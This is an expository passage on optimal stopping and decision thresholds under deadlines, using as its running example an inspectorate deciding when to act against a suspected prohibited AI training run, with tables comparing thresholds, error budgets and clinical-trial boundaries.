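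The estimated risk can also fall without any special date, because the inspectorate does not know how large the risk is. Suppose the weekly risk is constant, but is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The inspectorate's estimate for the first week is the average, 11%. Each week that passes without the deadline arriving makes the lower figure more likely, so the estimate falls to 6.8% after five weeks and 4.1% after ten. An inspectorate that starts with very little idea of the deadline may therefore have good reason to raise its threshold over time, even though the true risk never changes.

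Camboni and Durandard (2024), in *Comparative Statics for Optimal Stopping Problems in Nonstationary Environments*, prove the matching result for evidence that arrives continuously. If the deadline leaves the decision-maker worse off than an immediate decision would, the waiting region shrinks while the risk is rising and widens while it is falling. They also point out that when the deadline only removes the opportunity to decide, the risk works like a discount rate, so someone who may lose the chance to collect a reward should treat the reward as losing value at that rate.

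### When missing the deadline is not so bad

The condition that d must be at least 0.5 comes from the expected loss of a blind guess, which is 0.5 for an inspectorate at even odds. If missing the deadline carries a smaller loss, that inspectorate would rather run out of time than decide, so an approaching deadline gives it a reason to wait.

The threshold could rise if someone better placed to judge takes over at the deadline. Suppose that on a fixed date the case passes to an agency that has full access to the facility and always finds the truth, and that the handover carries a loss of 0.10. On the last Monday before the handover, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 at every p, so the inspectorate should decide then only if p is below 0.15 or above 0.85. The threshold for acting is 0.74 when the handover is far away, 0.80 with four weeks to go, and about 0.85 in the last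 two weeks.

Camboni and Durandard prove a general version. If the truth will come out at a random time, the waiting region widens when the chance of this happening soon is growing and narrows when that chance is shrinking. The best threshold for an inspectorate that hopes for a whistleblower therefore depends on whether disclosure is becoming more or less likely.

The acting threshold can still fall as the date approaches when the handover penalty is below 0.5. With a penalty of 0.30, for example, it falls only to 0.65, and the waiting region never closes. Frazier and Yu's condition is sufficient for the region to shrink, but not necessary.

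With unequal stakes, the loss from missing the deadline must be at least AB/(A+B), the expected loss at the one-shot threshold, where acting and dropping the matter are equally bad. If a false alarm (A) is three times as bad as a miss (B), missing the deadline must be at least 0.75 times as bad as a miss. An inspectorate whose unfinished cases count as dismissed meets the condition automatically, because its expected loss at the deadline is Bp, the same as if it had dropped the case earlier.

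### When better evidence is on the way

Both of these reversals follow from a more general principle. The waiting region is the set of values of p at which the best plan that involves waiting is better than deciding immediately. If the value of deciding immediately stays the same over time, the region can change only if the value of continuing does. Camboni and Durandard show that the region shrinks if the value of continuing falls at every p, and widens if it rises at every p. The copying argument for a fixed deadline is one way to show that the value of continuing falls.

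That much follows almost from the definitions. It was harder to show that the thresholds move continually, since nobody can write down a formula for them. Camboni and Durandard prove it by contradiction, assuming that a threshold stays flat for a while. The value of continuing must join the value of deciding smoothly at the threshold, so its slope there would also have to stay constant. But if continuing is becoming steadily less valuable inside the region, the slope must change under the equation that governs the value. The result doesn't apply to weekly reports because they come in steps, so their thresholds can stay level for a week.

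The principle covers changes in the evidence as well as in the deadline. Camboni and Durandard use "learning speed" for the rate at which new evidence moves p. If learning slows, perhaps because the investigator is getting tired, the waiting region shrinks and later decisions are less accurate. The opposite happens if learning speeds up, perhaps because the investigator is getting better at reading the evidence. A falling cost of information also widens the region. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a fast enough fall in costs can outweigh the forces that push a threshold down.

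The result about rising learning speed applies when there is no final date. When there is one, the prospect of better evidence raises the threshold, while the approaching deadline lowers it. Suppose two reports are left before a known deadline. The first arrives next Monday and will be right 60% of the time. The second arrives a week later, after inspectors enter the building, and will be right 90% of the time. Each report costs 0.05. The threshold for acting is 0.81 now. It rises to 0.85 after the first report, when only the inspectors' report is still to come, and drops to 0.50 after the second.

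An authority at p = 0.83 should therefore act if the site visit is two weeks away but wait if it is one week away. In this example, the visit accounts for almost all the value of waiting. If there were no report next Monday and waiting the week still meant a loss of 0.05, the present threshold would be 0.80 instead of 0.81.

In *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022) computed the best thresholds for a decision-maker who knows in advance that conditions will change partway through a decision. The decision-maker faces a long series of decisions and wants the highest reward per unit of time. When the quality of the evidence changed once, the thresholds followed one of three patterns. In all three, a one-way change in evidence quality produced a one-way change in behaviour.

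Changes in the reward for a correct decision produced five patterns, some of them more complicated. If the reward starts very low and will jump later, the best threshold is infinite until the jump, so no evidence is strong enough to justify deciding early. If the reward starts very high and will drop, the thresholds collapse just before the drop, so that every decision is made while the reward is still high. With less extreme changes, a threshold can move one way and then the other. The equivalent for an inspectorate would be a known change in B, the benefit of stopping a real violation. If stopping a run is worth much less once the developer has copied a partly trained model to another site, the thresholds should collapse before the copy is due, even if the run has months left.

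Whether a change in evidence quality should raise or lower the threshold also depends on where the threshold was before. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, gave volunteers a task in which the evidence improved or got worse at a predictable moment. When it improved, the best response was usually to raise the threshold, because the stronger evidence was worth waiting for. When it got worse, someone with a high threshold should have lowered it to avoid wasting time on weak evidence, but someone who had been deciding very hastily could still gain by raising it. The volunteers tended to adjust in the right direction, though the correlations were weak (0.34 for improving evidence and 0.26 for worsening evidence).

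### When long indecision is itself informative

Thresholds can also fall when there is no deadline and the quality and cost of evidence stay constant. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) explain why most fully in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, the published version of their 2015 paper. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between two options of unknown value. Before seeing any evidence, she believes that each value follows a normal distribution. She then watches a noisy signal of each value, at a constant cost per unit of time, until she picks an option and receives its value.

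The best rule is to stop gathering evidence once the expected difference between the options reaches a threshold. Fudenberg and his co-authors prove that this threshold always falls and approaches zero. It has to, because the options might be almost equally good. If the threshold settled at some positive level, the decision-maker would see some chance of never reaching it and gathering evidence forever.

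The threshold falls because each new piece of evidence changes her estimate less than the last, and because long indecision suggests that she would lose little by choosing wrongly. In the long run, each time the observation period doubles, the threshold on the expected difference drops to about a quarter of its previous value.

Camboni and Durandard separate these two reasons by studying a case where every error is equally bad, however close the options are. They show that the waiting region still shrinks throughout, whatever the decision-maker believed at the start, as long as the unknown quantity can take more than two values. The slowdown in learning is therefore enough by itself to lower the threshold.

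The threshold also falls for an investigator who knows what is at stake but not how good the evidence is. Fudenberg and colleagues expect a slower decline here, because only the slowdown in learning lowers the threshold. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) likewise find in *Time-varying decision boundaries* that the best thresholds can vary over time solely because the decision-maker does not know how difficult the problem is, even with no deadline and no penalty for gathering evidence.

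Whether a threshold appears to rise or fall can depend on how one measures it. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* studies tasks that mix easy and difficult problems, and measures the threshold by the amount of evidence in favour of one answer. By this measure, the best threshold may fall, rise or stay level, depending on the mix. When all problems have the same known difficulty, very easy ones need little evidence because each piece is reliable, and harder ones need more. But if the evidence is worthless, it is best to guess at once. Someone who gradually realises that a problem is moderately difficult may therefore need more evidence in favour of one answer than before.

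A larger lead does not always mean a higher probability. A lead of two reports that are right 70% of the time gives p = 0.84, while a lead of four that are right only 55% of the time gives p = 0.69. Fudenberg and his co-authors similarly warn that in their model, the threshold on the expected difference always falls, but the threshold on the raw signal may not fall steadily. This is because the same signal supports a different estimate after a longer period.

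Under the draft ban on runs above 10^24 operations, both reasons would apply to an inspectorate if the evidence concerns the size of a run and the harm from a prohibited run grows with the amount by which it exceeds the limit. If months of reports leave the inspectors unsure which side of the limit a run is on, it is probably close to the limit. Letting it continue would do little harm, so there is less reason to gather more reports. But if any breach would do the same damage, for instance because other countries would stop complying, a narrow breach would matter as much as a large one. The threshold would still fall, but only because the inspectors would learn less from each new report.

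## What changes when the choice is only between acting and waiting?

So far, the inspectorate has had to pay for each further report, so closing an unpromising case could save money. But an enforcer can often leave a file open at almost no cost and return to it if new evidence arrives. If the reports keep coming anyway, the inspectorate never needs to dismiss a suspicion before the deadline, and only the threshold for acting matters.

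Waiting is still risky because a real run may finish before the inspectorate acts. Stopping a real run in time brings a gain of B, and acting against an innocent facility brings a loss of A. Not acting, or acting after a real run has finished, brings zero. An innocent facility has no run to finish, so the inspectorate can wrongly shut it down in any week.

*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori, Groenewald and Karatzas, revised August 2026) studies a problem of this kind. An observer can claim a prize without knowing whether its value is positive or negative, but can learn about the value from a noisy signal. The prize disappears at a random time, and a good prize tends to disappear sooner than a bad one.

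They argue that early rejection never helps. If a plan sometimes rejects the prize before the final date, the observer can instead wait and reject it on that date. The payoff from rejecting is zero either way, so the new plan is just as good. Waiting may even be better, because an observer who is still watching can respond to better news, but it makes no difference to an observer who is already certain that the prize is bad.

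The problem is closely related to deciding when to use an American call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on any day until the option expires. The holder never gains by discarding the option early. Acting on a suspicion corresponds to using the option, with the odds p/(1 − p) in place of the share price and A/B in place of the fixed price.

### A rule for one more report

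Suppose the inspectorate can act today or wait for one last report, which arrives next Monday and is right with probability q. The weekly completion risk is h. For now, suppose also that the inspectorate would notice if the run finished, so p already accounts for the fact that it hasn't.

If the facility is innocent, waiting helps when the report is right, because the inspectorate then avoids a false alarm. The probability of this is q. If the violation is real, waiting does harm in two cases: the run may finish during the week, or it may continue while the report wrongly exonerates the facility. Together these have probability h + (1 − h)(1 − q), which simplifies to 1 − (1 − h)q. Acting today is therefore better than waiting if

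pB[1 − (1 − h)q] > (1 − p)Aq

The inspectorate should also never act below the one-shot threshold, where it would expect to do more harm than good. Combining the two conditions and writing them in terms of the odds gives the full rule:

act now if p/(1 − p) > (A/B) × max[1, q/(1 − (1 − h)q)]

The middle column below gives the resulting thresholds when reports are right 80% of the time and A = 3B. For comparison, the last column gives the best threshold when reports keep coming for as long as the run lasts and the completion risk is the same every week.

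| Weekly completion risk (h) | Acting threshold, one more report | Acting threshold, unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% or more | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An inspectorate at p = 0.88, with B = 1 and A = 3, has an expected gain of 0.88 − 0.12 × 3 = 0.52 from acting now. If the completion risk is 10%, waiting has an expected gain of 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.80 − 0.12 × 0.20 × 3, or about 0.56, so the inspectorate should wait. If the risk is 25%, the expected gain from waiting drops to about 0.46, so the inspectorate should act now. The two options have equal expected gains at a risk of about 16%.

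### When waiting is free until a known date

Suppose the inspectorate knows that the run cannot finish before a certain date, so h is zero until then. The inspectorate can read every report that arrives before that date and still act in time. Acting earlier is never better, and it is equally good only if the remaining reports could not change the decision.

When reports are right 80% of the time, an exonerating report divides the odds by four. With one report left and A = 3B, p must therefore be at least 0.92 to stay at or above 0.75 after an exonerating report. The minimum is 0.98 with two reports left and 0.995 with three. The threshold falls as the date approaches, but until the last few reports it is so high that the inspectorate should in practice wait.

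*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern for a tester who must keep the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit. The tester wants the best chance of detecting a violation by a certain date and gains nothing by detecting it sooner. If the noise in each observation follows a normal distribution, the best test never detects a violation before the date, because an extreme observation could still outweigh the earlier evidence, so it is the same as an ordinary test with a fixed number of observations. With yes-or-no reports, the best test can finish early once the evidence is too strong for the remaining reports to reverse, but it stays conservative until close to the date.

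A known date several months away is therefore a weak reason to act on moderate evidence today. The inspectorate's case for acting early has to rest on a disadvantage of waiting, such as the risk that the run will finish ahead of schedule.

### Urgency cannot justify acting below the one-shot threshold

As the completion risk rises, the threshold in the middle column falls from 0.92 to 0.75 and stays there, even if the run is certain to finish tomorrow. As with a fixed deadline, the threshold never falls below its one-shot value, because a false alarm does just as much harm when there is no time to wait for another report.

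If B = 9A, the threshold for one more report falls from 0.31 when h is zero to its minimum of 0.10 when h is 75%. An official who believes that a deadline justifies a threshold below 0.10 must think that B is larger or A smaller than the authority has assumed, and it would be better to argue for that directly.

If reports are right with probability q, the next one stops being worth the wait once the completion risk reaches 2 − 1/q. That risk is 89% when reports are right 90% of the time, 57% when they are right 70% of the time, and 33% when they are right 60% of the time. At this level, the chance that the run finishes during the wait exactly offsets the effect of an incriminating report on the odds. An inspectorate with poor sources therefore reaches its minimum threshold much sooner than one with good sources.

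Some authorities cannot lower their threshold because a law or treaty limits how often they may act wrongly. Clerico and colleagues also consider how a tester under such a limit should respond to urgency, when the value of a detection shrinks exponentially with time. The tester keeps a running score that starts at 1 and acts when it reaches 20, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. When the matter is urgent, the tester should keep the threshold at 20 but choose a score that reacts more strongly to each report, rising faster on incriminating evidence and falling faster on exonerating evidence.

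This detects violations sooner but can also miss more of them. Clerico and colleagues derive a simple, nearly optimal rule and show when it is certain to catch a real violation eventually. If reports are right 70% of the time, that guarantee fails when the value of a detection shrinks by more than about 29% a week. Some real violations would then never reach a score of 20, however long the tester continued.

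### Looking more than one report ahead

The rule for one more report leaves out later reports, so it understates the value of waiting. The error is largest when the completion risk is low. At a weekly risk of 10%, the threshold should be 0.94 if reports will keep coming, but the rule gives 0.90. At 50%, the two thresholds agree to two decimal places, because a real run would rarely last long enough for a third or fourth report to matter.

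Mathematicians call such a rule a one-stage look-ahead, or myopic, rule. *A Forward Algorithm for Solving Optimal Stopping Problems* uses it as an early step in a method that repeatedly revises the stopping rule. Each revision stops no earlier than the one before and has an expected payoff at least as high, so the myopic rule never stops later than the best one. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, looking one stage ahead is enough when the problem is "monotone", meaning that once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever happens next. The inspectorate's problem is generally not monotone, because an exonerating report can bring p back below the threshold.

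If the completion risk is constant and the evidence arrives as a continuous stream, there is an exact formula that takes all future evidence into account. It comes from the "hiring problem" in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, by Ekström and Wang, in which a company tests a job candidate who may be good or bad. The company gains if it hires a good candidate and loses if it hires a bad one. During testing, the candidate may accept another company's offer, and a good candidate may receive such offers at a higher rate.

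For an inspectorate, the good candidate corresponds to a real run, and the rival offer corresponds to its completion. Let λ be the rate at which a real run finishes, so that its average remaining time is 1/λ, and let s again measure how clearly the drift in the evidence stands out from the noise. An innocent facility has no completion rate, and we leave out the company's discounting of future benefits. Write φ for the odds and B(1 − p)v(φ) for the expected gain from the best plan. While it is best to wait, v satisfies

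½ s² φ² v″ = λ φ v′

The left-hand side is the gain from learning and the right-hand side is the expected loss from completion. The solution that is zero when φ is zero has the form v = Cφ^γ, with γ = 1 + 2λ/s². At the acting threshold, v must equal the value of acting now, φ − A/B, and the two must also have the same slope. These two conditions determine C and the threshold:

threshold odds = (A/B) × (1 + s²/2λ)

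The threshold odds for acting are therefore the one-shot odds, A/B, multiplied by a factor that depends on the speed of learning relative to the speed of completion. Suppose someone starting from even odds would identify the truth 59% of the time after a week of evidence (s² = 0.2). If A = 3B and a real run has ten weeks left on average, the factor is 2 and the acting threshold is 0.86. The threshold rises to 0.90 if the average is twenty weeks and falls to 0.82 if it is five. As λ approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, which matches the last column of the table when h is zero.

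The threshold would be higher if the deadline could also arrive when the facility is innocent, for example if the host government withdraws its permission for inspections and makes any further action impossible. With an average of ten weeks left, it would be 0.89 instead of 0.86. Waiting would be more attractive because the deadline might also prevent the inspectorate from shutting down an innocent facility.

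The odds in the formula also include evidence from the wait itself, which no report contains. A good candidate is more likely to have left the market by now, so one who is still available is a little less likely to be good. Similarly, if a finished run would be visible, each week without one is weak evidence that there is no run. If a run would have a 10% chance of finishing each week, each week without a finished run multiplies the odds that one exists by 0.9. An inspectorate that starts at p = 0.80, then receives no reports and sees no finished run for ten weeks, should therefore end up at p = 0.58.

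### How response time moves the deadline

An order to shut down a facility may take weeks to have any effect. If a run will finish in eight weeks and the response time is three weeks, the inspectorate must decide within five. The threshold therefore reaches its one-shot level three weeks before the run finishes.

When the completion date is uncertain, the response time has two effects. First, it determines which week's completion risk the rule should use. If the response time is two weeks, acting today stops the run in two weeks, and acting next Monday stops it in three. Waiting until Monday loses the chance to stop the run only if it finishes between those two dates, so h should be the risk for the third week from now, not the first.

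Second, the run may finish before even an immediate order takes effect. If G is the chance that a real run will still be unfinished when the order takes effect, acting now brings only B × G on average, so the one-shot threshold rises to A/(A + BG).

The two effects can move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose that reports are right 80% of the time, A = 3B, and the completion risk is 10% in each of the next two weeks and 50% in the third. An inspectorate that can stop a run immediately should act at 0.90. If it takes two weeks to respond, G is 0.81, but the relevant completion risk is 50%, and the threshold falls to 0.83. If the risk were 10% in every week, only the second effect would remain, and the threshold would rise to 0.91 with a two-week response time or 0.96 with a ten-week one.

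In Dayanik and Yu's model, a delay before a decision took effect left the threshold unchanged if the risk of the deadline arriving was constant, because a deadline that arrived during the delay cancelled right and wrong decisions alike. When the choice is only between acting and waiting, a shutdown does an innocent facility the same harm however slowly the order takes effect, while a guilty facility may finish its training run first. Delay therefore reduces the expected benefit of ordering a shutdown without reducing the expected harm of a mistaken one.

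### When nobody can see that the run has finished

A developer could finish a run in secret and keep the model. The inspectorate would then never learn that it was too late. The absence of news about completion would no longer be evidence of innocence, so the inspectorate would have to base p on the reports alone.

Let S be the chance that a real run is still unfinished today. Acting against a real run now brings B × S on average, so the inspectorate should replace B with B × S throughout the rule:

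act now if p/(1 − p) > (A/BS) × max[1, q/(1 − (1 − h)q)]

As the expected completion date passes, S falls and the first factor grows. The threshold can then rise again after an earlier fall. Suppose a real run cannot finish this week and has a 10%, 45%, 35% and 10% chance of finishing in each of the following four weeks. For A = 3B and reports that are right 80% of the time, the rule for one more report gives these thresholds, one row per week:

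| Completion risk in the coming week (h) | Chance that a real run is unfinished (S) | Threshold if completion is visible | Threshold if completion is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 78% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Looking beyond the next report noticeably changes only the first row. Since the run cannot finish that week, the inspectorate should wait for the report unless p is above 0.97.

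An inspectorate with the same reports would act in the same week under either of the last two columns. In the fourth row, suppose the reports alone give p = 0.87, or odds of about 6.7. If completion would be visible and the run has not finished, the inspectorate should multiply those odds by 0.45, which gives odds of about 3 and p = 0.75. The inspectorate is then exactly at the threshold in both columns. The threshold in the last column appears to rise because that column does not adjust the evidence for the time that has passed.

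*Grab It Before It's Gone* proves in general that being able to see the deadline pass does not improve the best plan, because the observer could learn only that it is too late for any decision to matter. For an inspectorate, the proof assumes that acting after the training run is complete has exactly zero value. It would fail if a late shutdown still had some value, for example because inspectors could seize the model before anyone used it. The paper leaves the case of late rewards for future work.

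The distinction also explains why the thresholds in their paper can take complicated shapes. Campbell and his co-authors measure the evidence by the probability from the signal alone. They warn that under their general assumptions, the threshold may rise at some times and fall at others. They conjecture that it never jumps under these assumptions, but they could not prove it.

In one of their numerical examples, a good prize is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and the good prize disappears faster. The threshold rises for most of the period because a good prize is less and less likely to still be available, then falls steeply near the end because the final date is close. At that date, a good prize has a 37% chance of still being there and a bad one 67%, so the threshold ends at 0.67/(0.67 + 0.37), or about 0.65. If prizes never disappeared, it would end at 0.50.

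In another example, the threshold falls throughout because the penalty for claiming a bad prize shrinks quickly enough to offset the decline in the value of a good one. In a third example, the threshold changes suddenly. It rises when the chance that a good prize is still available drops sharply, and it falls when the penalty for a bad prize drops sharply.

The pattern is much simpler if the probability accounts for the fact that no completion has been seen. Campbell and his co-authors give conditions under which the threshold on this adjusted probability never rises and has no jumps. If the cost of a false alarm is constant, the conditions mainly require that the completion risk never falls. This agrees with the third column of the table, where the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.75.

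An inspectorate could therefore easily go wrong by combining the two methods. If it uses p from the reports alone but applies the thresholds for visible completion, it will act too readily against a facility whose run, if there was one, has probably finished. If it reduces p because no completion has appeared and also replaces B with B × S, it will count the same fact twice and act too reluctantly.

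### Harm that builds up from week to week

So far, we have assumed that the inspectorate loses the whole benefit of stopping a run at the moment the run finishes. In practice, the benefit could also shrink gradually. For instance, a partly trained model may already be useful, so stopping the run halfway might prevent only part of the harm.

The same formula covers this case if S stands for the share of the original benefit that is still available. It also helps to write f for the share of the original benefit that would disappear in the coming week, so that f = S × h. Whenever another report is still worth considering, the rule then becomes

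act now if p/(1 − p) > (A/B) × q/[(1 − q)S + qf]

A large loss in the coming week raises f and lowers the threshold, because waiting would allow more harm. Large losses that have already happened lower S, which raises the threshold because there is less left to save. The inspectorate should therefore keep f and S separate. When a run has already done most of its damage, that past damage is a reason to demand stronger evidence before acting, even though the run can seem very urgent.

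Two real runs that would each cause the same total harm over ten weeks can have thresholds that move in opposite directions. The first run does all its harm when it finishes at the end of the tenth week. With A = 3B and reports that are right 80% of the time, its threshold for one more report stays at 0.92 for nine weeks and falls to 0.75 in the tenth. The second run does a tenth of its harm each week. Its threshold rises from 0.90 in the first week to 0.97 in the tenth, because f stays the same while S shrinks. An invisible run that is equally likely to finish in any of the ten weeks has the same rising thresholds as the second run.

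In *Opportunistic Detection Rules*, Zhang, Moustakides and Poor (2016) found a similar reversal. Their tester takes up to 50 observations and may stop early only to declare a violation. Each observation adds a delay penalty of 1 if the violation is real and 0 if it is not. False alarms and misses carry equal penalties, and the tester starts with even odds of a violation.

When the penalty for an error is 20, the threshold falls as the last observation approaches. When the penalty is 2, the threshold rises, and when it is 10, the threshold slightly overshoots its final level. All three thresholds are level until roughly the last ten observations and end at the one-shot threshold of 0.50.

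When an error costs 2, the tester should at first declare a violation even if one is less likely than not. This is consistent with the minimum of A/(A + B) because B must include everything that acting now would save. Early on, declaring a real violation saves the delay costs of the remaining observations as well as the cost of a miss. By the last observation, it saves only the cost of a miss, so B is smaller and the one-shot threshold has risen to 0.50. When an error costs 20, the delay costs are smaller by comparison, and the value of further evidence affects the threshold more than they do.

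Zhang and colleagues also studied a tester who learns that an observation is the last only when it arrives, and must then decide at once. Each observation has the same chance of being the last. The best rule uses the one-shot threshold for the last observation and a fixed threshold, which can be higher or lower, for all earlier ones. In examples with an average of 20 observations, the earlier threshold is higher when the penalty is 10 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, but lower when the penalty is 20 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. In the second example, declaring early mainly avoids the penalties for delay, so evidence that was strong enough to act on earlier may be too weak at the last observation.

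## Are findings made close to the deadline more often wrong?

A finding made close to the deadline is more often wrong if the threshold has fallen by then, because the threshold is roughly the share of findings that will turn out to be right. If an inspectorate acts against 100 facilities as soon as p reaches 0.90, about 10 will be innocent. If it acts against another 100 at 0.75, because their runs would finish that week, about 25 will be innocent. Both numbers will be slightly lower in practice, since a weekly report usually raises p a little past the threshold.

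For the reason Parmigiani gives, this match holds even if the inspectorate checks the evidence every week and stops when it likes. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, tested this by simulation. A coin toss decided whether each simulated experiment contained a real effect. Sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the experiment had 25 observations. Rouder then grouped the experiments that had ended at the same odds and counted how many contained a real effect. The counts agreed with the stated odds, apart from random error. When sampling instead stopped as soon as a conventional significance test reached the 5% level, about 11.5% of the experiments without an effect gave false positives, rather than 5%.

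Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, prove a version that covers moving thresholds. The share of positive findings that are false is at most 1 minus the lowest threshold the investigators use, however often they look at the data. So an inspectorate whose threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.75 can promise only that no more than 25% of its findings are wrong, even though its early findings are wrong less often.

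The proof assumes that the starting probabilities match the real frequencies. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) shows that stated odds can fail to match the true odds when investigators choose their starting probabilities for convenience. An inspectorate enforcing a new ban would have no record of past violations on which to base its starting probability. Suppose it starts at p = 0.20 when only 5% of the facilities it suspects have a real run. All its odds are then 4.75 times too high. Out of 100 findings made when the calculated probability reaches the higher threshold of 0.90, 35 would be wrong instead of 10. At the lower threshold of 0.75, 61 would be wrong instead of 25.

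### Why the longest investigations are the least reliable

The investigations with the most evidence produce the least accurate findings because an inspectorate that stops once the evidence is strong enough settles the clear cases early. The cases left near the deadline are the ones where the reports have contradicted each other. If someone else ended each investigation at an arbitrary moment, the longest ones would be the most accurate, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out.

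Suppose there are 1,000 suspected facilities, half of them with real runs, and three reports on each will arrive before the deadline. As before, reports are right 70% of the time, reading one carries a penalty of 0.05, and either error carries a penalty of 1. The best plan is to read two reports on every facility and a third only if they disagree. The first two agree in 580 cases, so the inspectorate drops 290 cases and acts against 290 facilities, of which 45, or about 16%, are innocent. In the other 420 cases, the first two reports cancel out and the third decides. The inspectorate acts against 210 of these facilities at p = 0.70, and 63, or 30%, are innocent. Accuracy also dropped with time in Frazier and Yu's model, where the deadline was uncertain.

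### Why it can still be best to act

Suppose the inspectorate kept its threshold at 0.84 in the last week and so dropped the 210 late cases. This would spare 63 innocent facilities but let 147 real runs finish, which does more harm than good if the two errors are equally harmful. If a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss, the 63 false alarms would be as bad as 189 misses, and the inspectorate should drop the cases. The one-shot threshold of 0.75 leads to the same decision, since p is 0.70.

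With those stakes, lowering the threshold to 0.75 by the last day minimises the expected loss, even though a quarter of the findings that only just reach it are wrong.

This calculation adds up harms to different people. The extra false alarms harm the owners and staff of innocent facilities, while the benefit goes to everyone a real run might have endangered. With A = 3B and p at 0.80, the inspectorate should leave a facility alone if more reports are coming and shut it down if none are, so whether an innocent owner is shut down can depend on the reporting schedule rather than on anything the owner did.

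Late dismissals are also less reliable, which is another harm to the public. In the example with 1,000 facilities, 16% of the cases the inspectorate drops after two reports involve real runs, compared with 30% of those it drops after three.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

Medical statisticians usually set their thresholds differently. They first fix the probability that a useless drug will ever pass the trial, often at 2.5%, and then work out how strong the evidence must be each time a committee looks at the data. A trial with a few planned looks is called a group sequential design.

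The usual measure of evidence is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between the results so far and what a useless drug would produce on average. If the committee looks only once, at the end, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of scoring above 1.96.

Each additional look at the data gives a useless drug another chance to pass by luck. *Lecture 4*, from a University of Washington course on clinical trials, gives the error rates for a test that checks for a difference in either direction at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five and 24.8% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. An inspectorate that applied such a test every week would also become more likely to get a false positive as the weeks went on.

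In 1977, Pocock proposed raising the critical value by the same amount at every look. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a critical value that starts very high and then falls. The table gives both sets of critical values for five equally spaced looks and a total false-positive rate of 2.5%. The last two columns give the corresponding p for a drug that only just passes. The calculation starts with equal odds that the drug is useless or that it has an effect a single test at the end would detect 90% of the time.

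| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | p at Pocock's boundary | p at O'Brien–Fleming's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Pocock's boundary corresponds to a nearly constant threshold on p. Its weakness is that a drug with a z-score of 2.2 at the last look fails, even though it would have passed a single test. According to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock himself recommends against the procedure. O'Brien and Fleming's last value is close to 1.96, so the earlier looks hardly affect the final test. But their threshold on p falls sharply, and about 20% of the drugs that only just pass at the last look are useless.

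This fall comes from how the z-score is scaled, not from the downsides of delay. The z-score at each look is the running total of the evidence divided by the square root of the number of looks so far. O'Brien and Fleming's critical values are 4.562 divided by the same square root, so the running total has to reach the same level at every look. A useless drug has very little chance of passing early, and most of its 2.5% chance of passing comes near the end.

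*Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) describes this kind of boundary as the most common choice for trials with a single main outcome. One reason for using it is that a trial that stops early has collected little information about a drug's benefits and risks, so it should at least have found a large effect. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) similarly starts from the principle that looks based on less information should not get a disproportionately large share of the total error.

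Lan and DeMets made this sharing explicit in 1983. Under their method, the designers choose how much of the 2.5% to spend by each stage of the trial, which determines the critical values. The University of Washington lecture gives the example of a trial that ends after 200 deaths, with earlier looks after 58 and 110. The most popular schedule, which resembles O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, allows 0.003% by the first look, 0.25% by the second and the full 2.5% by the third, giving critical values of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97.

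The committee can look at the data at uneven intervals and need not fix the number of looks in advance, but when it looks must not depend on the results. Halfway through a trial, this schedule has used 6% of the allowed chance of a false positive, whereas one that resembles Pocock's boundary has used 62%.

The same total chance of a false alarm can be divided over time in different ways. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2011), in *Sequential Testing with Uniformly Distributed Size*, study tests of whether an economic relationship has stayed stable over time. They propose giving equal periods equal shares of that chance, which they consider fair.

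Critical values still fall when the allowed false-positive rate is divided equally among the looks. For five looks and a total rate of 5%, Zhou and Ji give 2.33, 2.22, 2.12, 2.03 and 1.96. If a useless drug's test result exceeds a given level at the fourth look, it has often exceeded that level at an earlier one, so the critical value must drop for each look to add its full share of false positives.

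They also calculated boundaries for the same trial by backward induction, with a penalty for every patient and for each kind of error. After they adjusted the penalties to give the same 5% total, the critical values were 2.33, 2.22, 2.15, 2.09 and 1.91. The two boundaries are almost the same, so an outsider who sees an authority's threshold fall cannot tell whether the authority is responding to the harm of delay or dividing up an error budget.

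### What each approach promises an accused party

An error budget of 2.5% limits the chance that an innocent facility will ever face action, while a minimum threshold of 0.75 limits the share of findings that are wrong. Neither limit guarantees the other, because their relationship depends on how many of the suspected facilities have real runs.

Zhou and Ji give a formula for the highest risk that an innocent facility can face under a minimum threshold. The middle columns of the table below use this formula. The last column shows the share of findings that would be wrong under a 2.5% budget if the authority detects 90% of real runs.

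| Suspected facilities with a real run | Innocent facility's maximum risk, threshold at least 0.90 | Innocent facility's maximum risk, threshold at least 0.75 | Wrong findings under a 2.5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 73% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 2.7% |

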